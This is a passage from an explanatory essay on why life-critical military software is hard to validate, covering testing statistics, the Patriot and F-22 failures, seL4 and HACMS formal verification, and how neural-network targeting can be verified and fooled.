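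*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines the usual ways to avoid the long testing needed to show extreme reliability. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but Butler and Finelli found that these models still need far too much testing. Another way is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 missions, and their failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 100 million. But programmers may well make the same mistake in the same difficult place. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such extreme reliability, because confirming that two versions fail together only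 once in 100 million missions takes as many trials as confirming that a single program fails that rarely.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered good engineering practice and models of a system's structure as evidence. They found that combining all the evidence supports stronger claims than any one kind does, but not claims of ultra-high reliability for complex software. *IEC 61508*, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that, according to the standard itself, such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

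Whether testing is enough depends on the failure rate an army wants to claim. If an aircraft can carry the munition past real radars without releasing it, 3,000 trials are feasible, and testing could realistically support a claim of one failure in 1,000 missions. Testing alone could not show that the munition meets the airliner standard.

### Evidence from outside the trials

The best reply to these figures is that engineers usually have other evidence before the trials begin. They know how carefully a team worked and how similar software behaved in earlier weapons, and sometimes they have a machine-checked proof for part of the code. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with the trial results, but an optimistic assessor may choose starting assumptions that favor the software. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce that risk because the assessor makes only one modest claim and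 assumes the worst about everything else.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the munition's software has no fault that could cause a wrong attack, but does not estimate how often it would fail if it had one. The army wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in a million missions. The worst case is a faulty program that fails slightly more often than that, because it is the hardest to expose. Let x be the probability that such a program passes all n trials. After n clean trials, the probability that the software is faulty is 0.1x / (0.9 + 0.1x). This falls to 5% when x is 0.47, which takes about 750,000 clean trials instead of three million.

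If the army only needs the average failure probability to be below one in a million, about 40,000 clean trials are enough even in the worst case. The assessor who started from ignorance would need about a million. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the result depends heavily on the 90%. Lowering it to 80% raises the 750,000 trials to 1.6 million. An assessor who can't say where the 90% came from is still guessing, but at the start of the calculation instead of the end.

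Simulation is another way to get more trials. A thousand computers can run three million one-minute missions in 50 hours. Testers need fewer missions if they concentrate on dangerous situations. For example, a munition might lose its signal on one mission in 1,000. If testers simulate 3,000 missions with a signal loss and see no failures, they can conclude that the munition fails after at most one signal loss in 1,000. Failures after a signal loss then affect at most one mission in a million.

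But this calculation requires knowing how often signal losses really happen and simulating them realistically. If one real mission in 10,000 involves something that the simulator's builders left out, the munition could still fail that often, even after billions of clean simulated runs. Showing that such surprises happen on fewer than one mission in a million would again take about three million real missions. The same company also often builds both the simulator and the weapon. If its engineers believe that the first position after a signal loss is always accurate, they won't program the munition to check that position or the simulator to produce a bad one.

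### The clock at Dhahran

All of this arithmetic depends on the trials being representative. The US Army's trials of its Patriot air-defence system were not, and on 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery never fired, so this was not an unintended engagement, unlike the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the computer converted time.

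When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then examined only that region of sky, called the range gate. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer could keep only 24 bits, so the converted time fell short by about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick.

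After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. GAO gives these values:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives 3,750 miles per hour, which is slower and would make the last shift about 575 metres. The difference doesn't affect the explanation, because the battery had been running for more than 100 hours and could no longer track a Scud after about 20, when the shift was 137 metres.

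More tests of the usual kind would not have revealed this. The faulty conversion ran all the time, so every test that used the clock exercised it. A unit test at 100 hours would have shown an error of one part in a million, which a tester could easily accept without knowing that another part of the program would multiply it by the speed of a Scud. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound and to run for only a few hours in one place. They could have run 10,000 clean trials of an hour each, calculated an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, and still had a system that was certain to miss a Scud on its fifth day of continuous running. They would have learned more from one long trial than from all of those. The Army did run an endurance test after the war.

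On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army had Israeli data showing that the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The project office knew that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the shift grows steadily with time, that would take 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials didn't make this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so telling crews to restart every few hours would probably have been enough.

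The Israelis had this data because they attached recorders to their batteries. US commanders also had recorders but left them off, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down.

### The fighters at the date line

In February 2007, F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Okinawa on their first overseas deployment had computer failures at the international date line. Scharre writes that eight aircraft lost all their computers, relying on remarks that a retired general, Don Shepperd, made on CNN. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reproduces a transcript in which Shepperd says the aircraft lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications.

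Official accounts were milder and gave little detail. The Air Force's own article, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), mentions only a software issue in the navigation system. FlightGlobal reported that twelve aircraft turned back, and when it asked about the date line, the Air Force declined to discuss specifics for security reasons. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) later reported that the problem disabled navigation systems and hindered communications on six aircraft as they crossed the date line. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* also reports that navigation failed on six of the twelve. Several pilots tried and failed to restart their systems, and the fighters flew back to Hawaii with their refuelling tankers.

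The exact fault is still unclear. Time reported that the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code included no instructions for crossing the date line. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that the problem came from the jump in longitude from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east, not from the change of date. If so, a simple subtraction could have caused it. Software often writes western longitudes as negative numbers. An aircraft that flies from −179.9 to +179.9 degrees has moved 0.2 degrees, or about 22 kilometres at the equator, but a program that subtracts the two numbers gets 359.8 degrees.

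Whichever explanation is right, this fault was much easier to find than the one in the Patriot, because it needed only a flight across the International Date Line, not a rare combination of conditions or a long wait. Colonel Tom Bergeson told reporters that some things become clear only once pilots fly the aircraft. That is true of many faults, but a simulator can cross the date line in a few seconds. The squadron's earlier deployment to Alaska hadn't helped, because the route there from the mainland United States doesn't cross the line. A tester who grouped inputs by equivalence partitioning may well have put all ocean flights in one group.

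According to Time, a software patch was ready within 48 hours, and the Air Force began fixing roughly 87 aircraft. None of the flights those aircraft had made on the near side of the International Date Line had provided any information about this fault.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Unlike a fixed hazard such as the date line, an enemy looks for the conditions under which a weapon fails. The 3/n rule assumes that the failure probability p is the same in the trials and in use. Suppose the munition fails only after one particular sequence of signals, which occurs by chance on one mission in 10,000. Testers who fly 1,000 missions have about a 90% chance of never encountering it. An enemy who discovers the sequence can transmit it on every mission, raising p from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1. Even when the trials are done properly, their bound on p is correct only if nobody is looking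 for that sequence.

More trials of the same kind won't reliably find a failure triggered by a rare sequence of inputs, because each trial is just as unlikely to include that sequence. Red teams do better, but they can only try methods they know or can invent. Testers can also measure how the munition behaves when its inputs are wrong, whatever the cause. A munition that enters its safe state whenever its position sources disagree will withstand many tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

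Software also changes during a war. The Patriot project office learned more about the Scuds with each launch and modified the software six times during the conflict. Each new version had been tested less than the one it replaced, but keeping the old version could be worse. The version that corrected the clock error was ready on 16 February but didn't reach Dhahran until the 26th, one day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to transport.

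## Proving software correct

Testers can't try every input to a program. In formal verification, engineers instead prove mathematically that the program has a stated property for every input, and a computer checks the proof.

Proving software correct starts with a specification, which states the required property in formal logic so that it has only one meaning. It also requires a mathematical model of what the program does, which tools usually derive from the code and from fixed rules about the effect of each instruction. The proof then shows that the model meets the specification, in small steps that each follow from a rule of logic. Finding the steps can take years, but a fairly small program called a proof checker can confirm them automatically. The checker rejects a mistaken proof whether an expert or a language model wrote it.

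### A proof about three lines of code

Suppose the loitering munition sits in a launcher, software controls the latch that releases it, and the army wants the latch never to open without a valid authorisation. The authorisation is an order with an authentication code. This program runs each time an order arrives:

1. Set `release` to false.
2. Set `ok` to the result of `check(order)`, which is true if the order's code is valid and false otherwise.
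3. If `ok` is true, set `release` to true.

The latch opens if `release` is true at the end. The specification allows that only if the order is valid. Two cases are enough to prove that the program obeys it:

- If the order is invalid, line 2 makes `ok` false. Line 3 then does nothing, and `release` is still false from line 1.
- If the order is valid, the specification allows either value of `release`, so the program can't violate it.

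An order of 256 bits can take about 10^77 forms, and these two cases cover them all.

Verification tools often work more mechanically. They start from the property and go backwards through the program, calculating what must be true before each line for the property to hold at the end:

- Before line 3: if `ok` is true, the order must be valid. If `ok` is false, `release` may be true only if the order is valid.
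- Before line 2: if the order is invalid, `release` must be false.
- Before line 1: no condition remains, because line 1 makes `release` false.

The property therefore holds whatever state the computer starts in. If the programmer forgets line 1, the calculation stops at the condition required before line 2, which nothing guarantees. `release` might still be true from an earlier order, and a forged order would then open the latch. Testers who restart the computer before every test would never see this.

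The proof assumes that `check` works. A real `check` is much longer than three lines and needs its own proof, and no proof can rule out that the enemy has stolen the key. The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the program correctly, that the processor runs it correctly, that the latch has no short circuit, and that no other program on the same computer changes `ok` or `release`.

The specification has gaps too. A program consisting only of line 1 would satisfy it by never opening the latch, so engineers would add a second property, that every valid order opens the latch. An enemy could still open the latch by replaying last week's order, without violating either property, unless the definition of "valid" includes a running number. Neither property covers what the munition attacks after launch.

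### The seL4 kernel

The kernel keeps other programs away from `release`. It divides memory and processor time among programs, passes messages between them and controls their access to the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need full privileges and leaves jobs such as file storage to ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 lines of C.

A program running on seL4 can use a resource only if it holds a capability, a token that refers to the resource and lists what the holder may do with it. Suppose the camera program holds a capability to send messages to the navigation program, but none for the memory that contains `release`. An intruder who replaces all of the camera program's code can then send false reports to the navigation program but can't open the latch.

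The central proof, completed in 2009, shows that the C code does only what the kernel's specification allows. According to the seL4 project, this rules out classes of errors such as buffer overflows. On some processors, a further proof covers the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, describes security proofs built on these. They show that a program can't modify data or gain authority beyond what the access policy allows. With stricter settings, it also can't learn another program's data without permission. These proofs apply only to particular configurations of seL4, and the multicore versions had no such proof when researchers found faults in them.

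*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team spent two person-years designing and writing the seL4 kernel, eleven more proving it correct, and another nine developing the methods and tools. The proof had about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of C. *PROMISE* (2026), a paper on automated proof, counts about 67,000 theorem-style declarations in seL4's proof files.

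At eleven person-years per 10,000 lines, verifying the F-22's 1.7 million lines would take nearly 1,900 person-years. This is a rough estimate, because the effort depends on the kind of program. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof together. A compiler works in separate passes that researchers can verify one at a time, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on each other. A compiler's correct behavior is also much easier to define.

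### What the seL4 proofs assume

The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. The later proof about machine code removed the compiler from this list on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains:

- The hardware has to behave as the model describes. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof no longer applies.
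- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors have to be correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have to load the kernel properly and put it in a consistent initial state.
- Some devices, such as network chips, can write to memory without going through the processor. They must not overwrite the kernel, so engineers have to verify their drivers or use hardware that restricts them.
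- The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. A program may be able to work out a secret from how long another program takes, and if that secret is a key, the enemy can forge orders with it.

Engineers can review 1,500 lines of assembly and start-up code far more thoroughly than a whole operating system. The seL4 project reports no correctness defects in the kernel's verified code in more than 15 years, but small defects in every class of its unverified code. This suggests that the proofs have confined the remaining faults to the unverified code, as one would expect.

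The C compiler CompCert offers more independent evidence. Fisher and colleagues write that researchers found 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. The testers spent six years of processor time looking for incorrect code generated by the verified part and found none.

### Two aircraft and a red team

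From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tried such methods on real vehicles. Its best-known tests used a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that can fly with or without a pilot.

The red team had the source code, the design documents and six weeks for each assessment. It also took part in design meetings, according to Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program*. The early tests excluded physical attacks, and everyone assumed the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, say they concentrated on remote attacks because an enemy can carry them out on many vehicles at once.

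At the start, the red team took over both aircraft. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the flying. The team took over the helicopter in less than an hour, as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. It got in through configuration and memory errors in components from other suppliers, and could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

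The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They used Ivory, a language that produces C code without memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter would ignore any malformed or unauthenticated message and eventually act on every valid one that reached it. Sixteen months into the programme, the red team spent another six weeks on the quadcopter and couldn't break in by radio.

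In the second phase, both aircraft had a flight computer, which kept them in the air, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground. The researchers installed seL4 on the mission computer. They put the security-critical code in one partition, and Linux and the camera software in another. They then gave the red team administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in through the camera. After six weeks, the team had found no way to escape the partition or disturb the flight. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight. The attack destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working.

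Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not specialists in formal verification, did the work on the helicopter. On 9 February 2017 it flew near Mesa, Arizona, while under cyberattack. One attack came from an infected device in a USB socket that mechanics normally use for data logging, and another from malicious camera software that tried to change the route. The attackers disabled some subsystems but couldn't affect the aircraft's safe operation.

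Accounts of the crew differ. DARPA writes that it was confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who never touched the controls. The final technical report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), explains that the safety pilot can override the autonomous system no matter what software it runs. The people on board were therefore in less danger than DARPA's account suggests.

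Two months later, the contractors staged a comparison of two versions of the quadcopter in Virginia. In the version with a known vulnerability, the attackers got from the camera's Linux system to the cryptographic keys, replaced them and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". In the secure version, they found only blank memory where the keys had been. They crashed Linux with a program that copies itself endlessly, but the ground station restarted Linux within seconds.

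In August 2021, DARPA invited anyone at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas to try to take over the quadcopter. Nobody succeeded, although hackers could still break into the camera software, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. For safety, the organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly.

### How much the failed attacks prove

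The article on the DEF CON trial calls the software "hack-proof", and DARPA writes that the attackers were mathematically guaranteed to stay in their partition. That guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions are true. The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, is more cautious, describing the aircraft as resilient against "most forms of attack" and reporting no memory corruption or failure of isolation in the verified components the team assessed.

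In the tests, skilled attackers with the source code took over both aircraft before the work and repeatedly failed afterwards. This is better evidence than most red-team results, because the attackers knew the design and, in the later tests, started from inside the aircraft. The results still don't provide a failure rate, since attacks aren't random trials and the 3/n rule doesn't apply. DEF CON adds less evidence, because conference attendees have far less than six weeks to attack.

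It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The engineers also added authentication, moved to a memory-safe language and separated the camera from the flight controls. The original quadcopter had almost no security, so almost any of these changes would have helped. Nobody had the red team attack a version with the same partitions on an ordinary, carefully written kernel. The main accounts also come from DARPA and its contractors, who had reason to present the programme as a success.

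The test inside the Linux partition is the strongest reason to credit the proofs. The attackers already had the access that authentication and memory safety are meant to prevent. Only the partition's separation could keep them from the flight controls, and the seL4 proofs cover exactly that separation.

### Properties that separation can't enforce

Most of the software on the two aircraft was not proved correct. Ivory rules out memory errors but not mistakes in a program's logic. The helicopter's camera software and data recorder ran largely unchanged inside Linux partitions. Its flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer.

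Separation was enough because the researchers chose properties that the layout of the software could enforce. One example is the rule that untrusted camera software can't influence the flight. If the camera program can communicate only through one trusted component, engineers have to check that component but can leave the camera's Linux system unverified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that returns diminish when a property depends on too many trusted components or on very large ones. Only an informal argument linked the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft.

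On the loitering munition, engineers could enforce the rule about the launcher latch this way by giving only the authorisation program access to the latch and then verifying that program. They couldn't do the same for the rule that the munition attacks only enemy radars, because that depends on the receiver, the position estimate, the radar library and the matching program, which have to exchange data. A mistake in any of them can lead to a wrong attack even if every partition remains intact.

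The rule is also hard to specify, because "enemy radar" has to be defined in formal logic using data that the munition can measure. A munition could provably follow the rule as specified and still dive at the weather radar.

A geofence, which keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area, is better suited to proof. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers added one to the helicopter. It rejects any route that crosses the boundary, and if the helicopter is about to leave the area, it makes the helicopter loiter inside. Fisher and colleagues say that the geofencing software was proved functionally correct and that seL4 protects it from tampering. The geofence can still fail if it receives a false position.

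### Valid commands that do harm

The HACMS contractors assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that crashes the aircraft. This made sense, because the crew of a military drone may have a good reason to destroy it. But Cofer and colleagues write that there is no straightforward mitigation if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity.

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, examine what such an attacker could do with properly formed, authenticated commands. They take three cases from earlier work on two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4:

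- ArduPilot's documentation says that the drone must not open its parachute while climbing, but the software doesn't enforce this. An attacker can order it to open the parachute anyway.
- PX4 accepts a maximum pitch rate of up to 1,800 degrees per second. With two other settings high, a rate of 221 was enough to crash the drone, only one degree per second above the default limit.
- A pilot accidentally sent too many route points and then uploaded a new mission. The drone began the new mission and then went back to points from the old one. An attacker could plant old points deliberately.

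The verified software in HACMS would not have detected such commands as attacks. Amorim and colleagues therefore add a monitor that checks each command against written rules, for example that the parachute may open only if the drone isn't climbing. They use seL4 to isolate the network software, so an intruder there can't send commands that bypass the monitor.

In simulation, the monitor detected all three attacks. The average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with PX4, but the drones remained controllable. The researchers wrote rules for these three attacks, so the result gives little indication of how the monitor would handle an unforeseen one. A rule can also block a sensible command. The researchers mention a skilled operator who opens the parachute against the rules to avoid a head-on crash.

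An enemy who captured a weapon's ground station could move the munition's box to cover the allied unit, and a verified program would carry out the order correctly. A monitor could block the order only if someone had given it the positions of friendly forces and kept them up to date.

### Making proofs cheaper

Reusing a proof spreads its cost. seL4 is open source, so an army that installs a verified configuration doesn't have to pay for its proof again. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that engineers can now build high-assurance systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing. This may be true where keeping components separate provides most of the assurance, but reusing seL4's proof wouldn't help with a new targeting program that needs its own.

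Automatic tools also reduce the effort required, but their results are weaker. In 2017, Facebook's tool Infer could analyse all of the company's Android and iOS code in four hours and a single change in under ten minutes, but it looked only for a few kinds of error, such as resource leaks. Fisher and colleagues write that the strongest methods at that time could handle programs of around 100,000 lines and required specialists with doctorates, and they argue that most software doesn't need such a proof.

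DARPA has tried to make the strong methods easier to use. Its CASE programme (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering) developed tools for finding weaknesses in a design and adding protective components, such as filters for incoming messages. Its PROVERS programme is developing tools to make proofs easier to repair and to help ordinary engineers write software that is easy to verify. Proofs need repair because a change to the code can invalidate them, and armies change software quickly during a war. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* calls formal methods affordable but also says that the tools are unpolished, take a long time to learn and need more investment at the start. It gives no figures for how much PROVERS has reduced the cost.

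Language models may reduce it further. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data. It proved 51.67% of them. An earlier attempt with GPT-4 proved 27.06%, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A proof counted only if Isabelle, seL4's proof checker, accepted all of it, so a wrong attempt wastes computing time but doesn't make the kernel less safe.

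The researchers gave the model theorems that people had already chosen to prove, along with the relevant definitions and previously proved helper theorems (lemmas). The original team had to work these out itself, which is a large part of verifying a new program, so the model's 52% success rate doesn't mean that it could have saved half of the eleven person-years. The model's task was closer to repairing proofs, where most of the definitions and lemmas already exist.

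General-purpose models have had trouble with this specialised work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that recognised a theorem as part of seL4 but misused one of the project's standard proof commands and cited lemmas that don't exist. This weakness may be temporary, since Zhang and colleagues got much further with a small model trained on the right material.

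If proofs become easy to produce, specifications will account for more of the remaining effort. A proof checker can confirm that the launcher program satisfies its specification, but if the army forgot to forbid acting on last week's order, the program can still pass. Someone who understands the mission still has to read the specification and notice the omission.

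## Targeting software that is learned from data

A weapon that recognises its targets in camera images usually has no such specification. Nobody knows how to describe, in terms of pixels, what a tank looks like from every angle, in snow or half hidden behind a barn. Instead, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures and have a computer adjust a neural network until its answers match most of the labels. The network is a long formula that can have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

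### Rules that nobody wrote

Suppose the army orders a second version of the loitering munition, which uses a camera and a neural network to hunt tanks. The network's inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The next layer of neurons does the same with those outputs, and the last layer gives a score for each class, such as "tank" or "truck". The network's output is the class with the highest score. During training, the computer calculates which small change to each weight would raise the score of the correct class, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next picture.

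The program that runs the trained network can be written in a few hundred lines, mostly multiplication and addition. A reviewer could check them in a day, and engineers could probably prove them correct. Neither the review nor the proof would show whether the munition mistakes bulldozers for tanks, because that depends on the network's weights. VGG-16, a well-known image-recognition network, has 138 million weights. Reading them at one per second would take more than four years, and no single weight would correspond to a feature such as a gun barrel.

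Test coverage is just as uninformative, because one picture runs practically every line of the program. It also takes both branches of the program's main decision, since some neurons have positive sums and others negative ones. Errors per thousand lines don't help either, because the same few hundred lines can run an excellent network or a useless one.

In its manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the US Department of Defense (2024) draws the same distinction between logic that people code and logic learned from patterns in training data. It warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different networks. The distinction also affects repairs. A programmer can fix the position check by adding the missing case, but to fix the bulldozer mistake, engineers add pictures of bulldozers and train again, which can change every weight and may make the network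 worse at recognizing something else.

In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of expert workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verifying autonomous systems. Without a requirement that defines what counts as a tank, engineers can verify little about a network trained to recognize tanks and must rely mostly on validation.

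### Conditions unlike the training data

A trained network can be accurate on pictures that resemble its training data and much worse on others. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks that researchers trained on photographs of German road signs and then tested on Belgian and Chinese ones. The researchers removed foreign signs without a German counterpart. The networks made these errors:

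| Size of picture | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 3.6% | 11.8% | 18.5% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 4.7% | 12.2% | 16.1% |

These were small networks with mostly two-valued weights, designed to save power, and larger ones would probably do better. But road signs are an easy case because governments standardise them and nobody tries to hide them.

Armies hide their vehicles and alter them during a war. Russian crews in Ukraine have welded metal sheds over their tanks as protection against drones, and a network trained on pre-war photographs has no examples of such tanks in its training data. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that training data match the conflict less and less as the surroundings and even the uniforms change. This mismatch can make a weapon miss a tank, which isn't an accident,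 but it can also make the weapon attack something harmless.

The network may give no warning when this happens. If it was trained to recognize only tanks and trucks, it has to divide its score between those two labels even when the camera shows a bulldozer, so it can give "tank" a high score.

Accuracy in use can also fall even when every picture resembles those the network learned from. Suppose the network recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In a test with 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles, it reports 450 real tanks and 5 false ones, so 99% of its reports are right. In combat, the munition flies over 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles. The network reports 9 real tanks and about 10 false ones, so more than half of its reports are wrong. This is one way to understand a caution from the think tank CNAS (2025) that technical measures of a component may not correlate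 directly with performance in operations.

### Pictures made to deceive

An enemy can also look for pictures that the network gets wrong. Like a false satellite signal, such a picture needs no break-in.

Training adjusts a network's weights to raise the score of the correct class. The attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how a small change in each pixel would lower that score. The changes can be tiny because there are so many of them. VGG-16 takes 150,528 input values. Suppose that, close to a particular picture, each value affects the "tank" score by either +0.01 or −0.01 per unit of change. If every value changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.04. If an attacker chooses each direction, the effects add up to 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Testers who add random noise to their pictures will therefore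 almost never find the changes an attacker can calculate.

An attacker can calculate a deceptive picture most easily with a copy of the network, but pictures that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task. Attackers in the field can't control every pixel, so they usually make a large change to a small area, with paint or a printed patch.

In the best-known physical test, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their network misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85% of the frames they checked. The network only classified signs that the researchers had already cropped from the images, and such a classifier is easier to attack than a system that searches a whole landscape with several sensors.

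It is uncertain how well such tricks would work in a war. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratory conditions, with full control of the data and access to the network's inner workings. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". An attack that works in the laboratory may fail in dust or at a steep angle, but an enemy can paint patterns on many roofs and needs only a few of them to work.

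### What a proof about a network establishes

Mathematicians can prove some properties of a trained network. The most common one is local robustness, which means that for one picture and a stated size of disturbance, the network's answer doesn't change. Let a be the picture, written as a list of brightness values, F(a) the class that the network gives it, and ε the largest change allowed in any one value. The property is

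- for every picture x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: F(x) = F(a)

A toy network is enough to show how a proof works. Its pictures have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with brightness between 0 and 1. It calculates

- h₁ = x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative
- h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- score = h₁ − h₂

and answers "tank" if the score is above 0.1. For the picture (0.8, 0.3), h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0.1, so the score is 0.4 and the answer is "tank". Now let ε be 0.1. Then x₁ can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, and x₂ anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

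The quick method is to find the range of each neuron separately. h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3, so the score is at least 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. That doesn't settle the matter, because the score has to stay above 0.1. But no picture in the range combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, so the estimate is too pessimistic. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a better one:

- If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, then h₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.3.
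- If x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, the score is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.2.

The answer is therefore "tank" for all infinitely many pictures in the range. With ε = 0.2, the property is false because the picture (0.6, 0.5) gives h₁ = h₂ = 0.1 and a score of 0.

Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2^300, or about 10^90. As in the example, the best tools first use ranges to settle as many cases as possible, then split only the rest.

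In the 2026 competition, 13 tools worked on networks ranging from about a hundred weights to the 138 million of VGG-16. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture. Smaller networks can also be hard to verify. The three road-sign networks had fewer than 2 million weights each, but no tool proved any of the 45 properties for them. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of these by finding, for each, an altered picture that changed the network's answer.

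The tools make mistakes too. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Unlike seL4's tools, most neural network verifiers don't yet produce a proof that a separate checker can confirm. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal. They also note that rounding can decide borderline cases, so a result may not hold on a processor that rounds differently.

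Engineers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but this tends to make it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 84% of the test pictures correctly, and for 66% of the pictures a tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in any colour value would alter the correct answer. Networks trained to withstand changes four times as large classified less than 58% correctly, with proofs for about 35%. An army would probably not accept a target recogniser that is wrong four times in ten, even if its answers were more stable.

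### Why a robust answer can be a wrong one

The formula requires only that F(x) equal F(a), whether or not the picture shows a tank. If the network mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, a robustness proof shows that it will keep making that mistake when the light changes slightly. A network that answers "tank" to every picture satisfies the formula, just as the launcher program is safe if it never opens the latch.

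A proof also covers only pictures close to the one the engineers chose. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 2/255, so it usually falls outside the range, as does an ordinary change of viewpoint. One set of problems in the competition tested whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. In one case the camera moved a hundredth of a millimetre, which a munition flying at 50 metres per second covers in a fifth of a microsecond. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties in this set and refuted 6.

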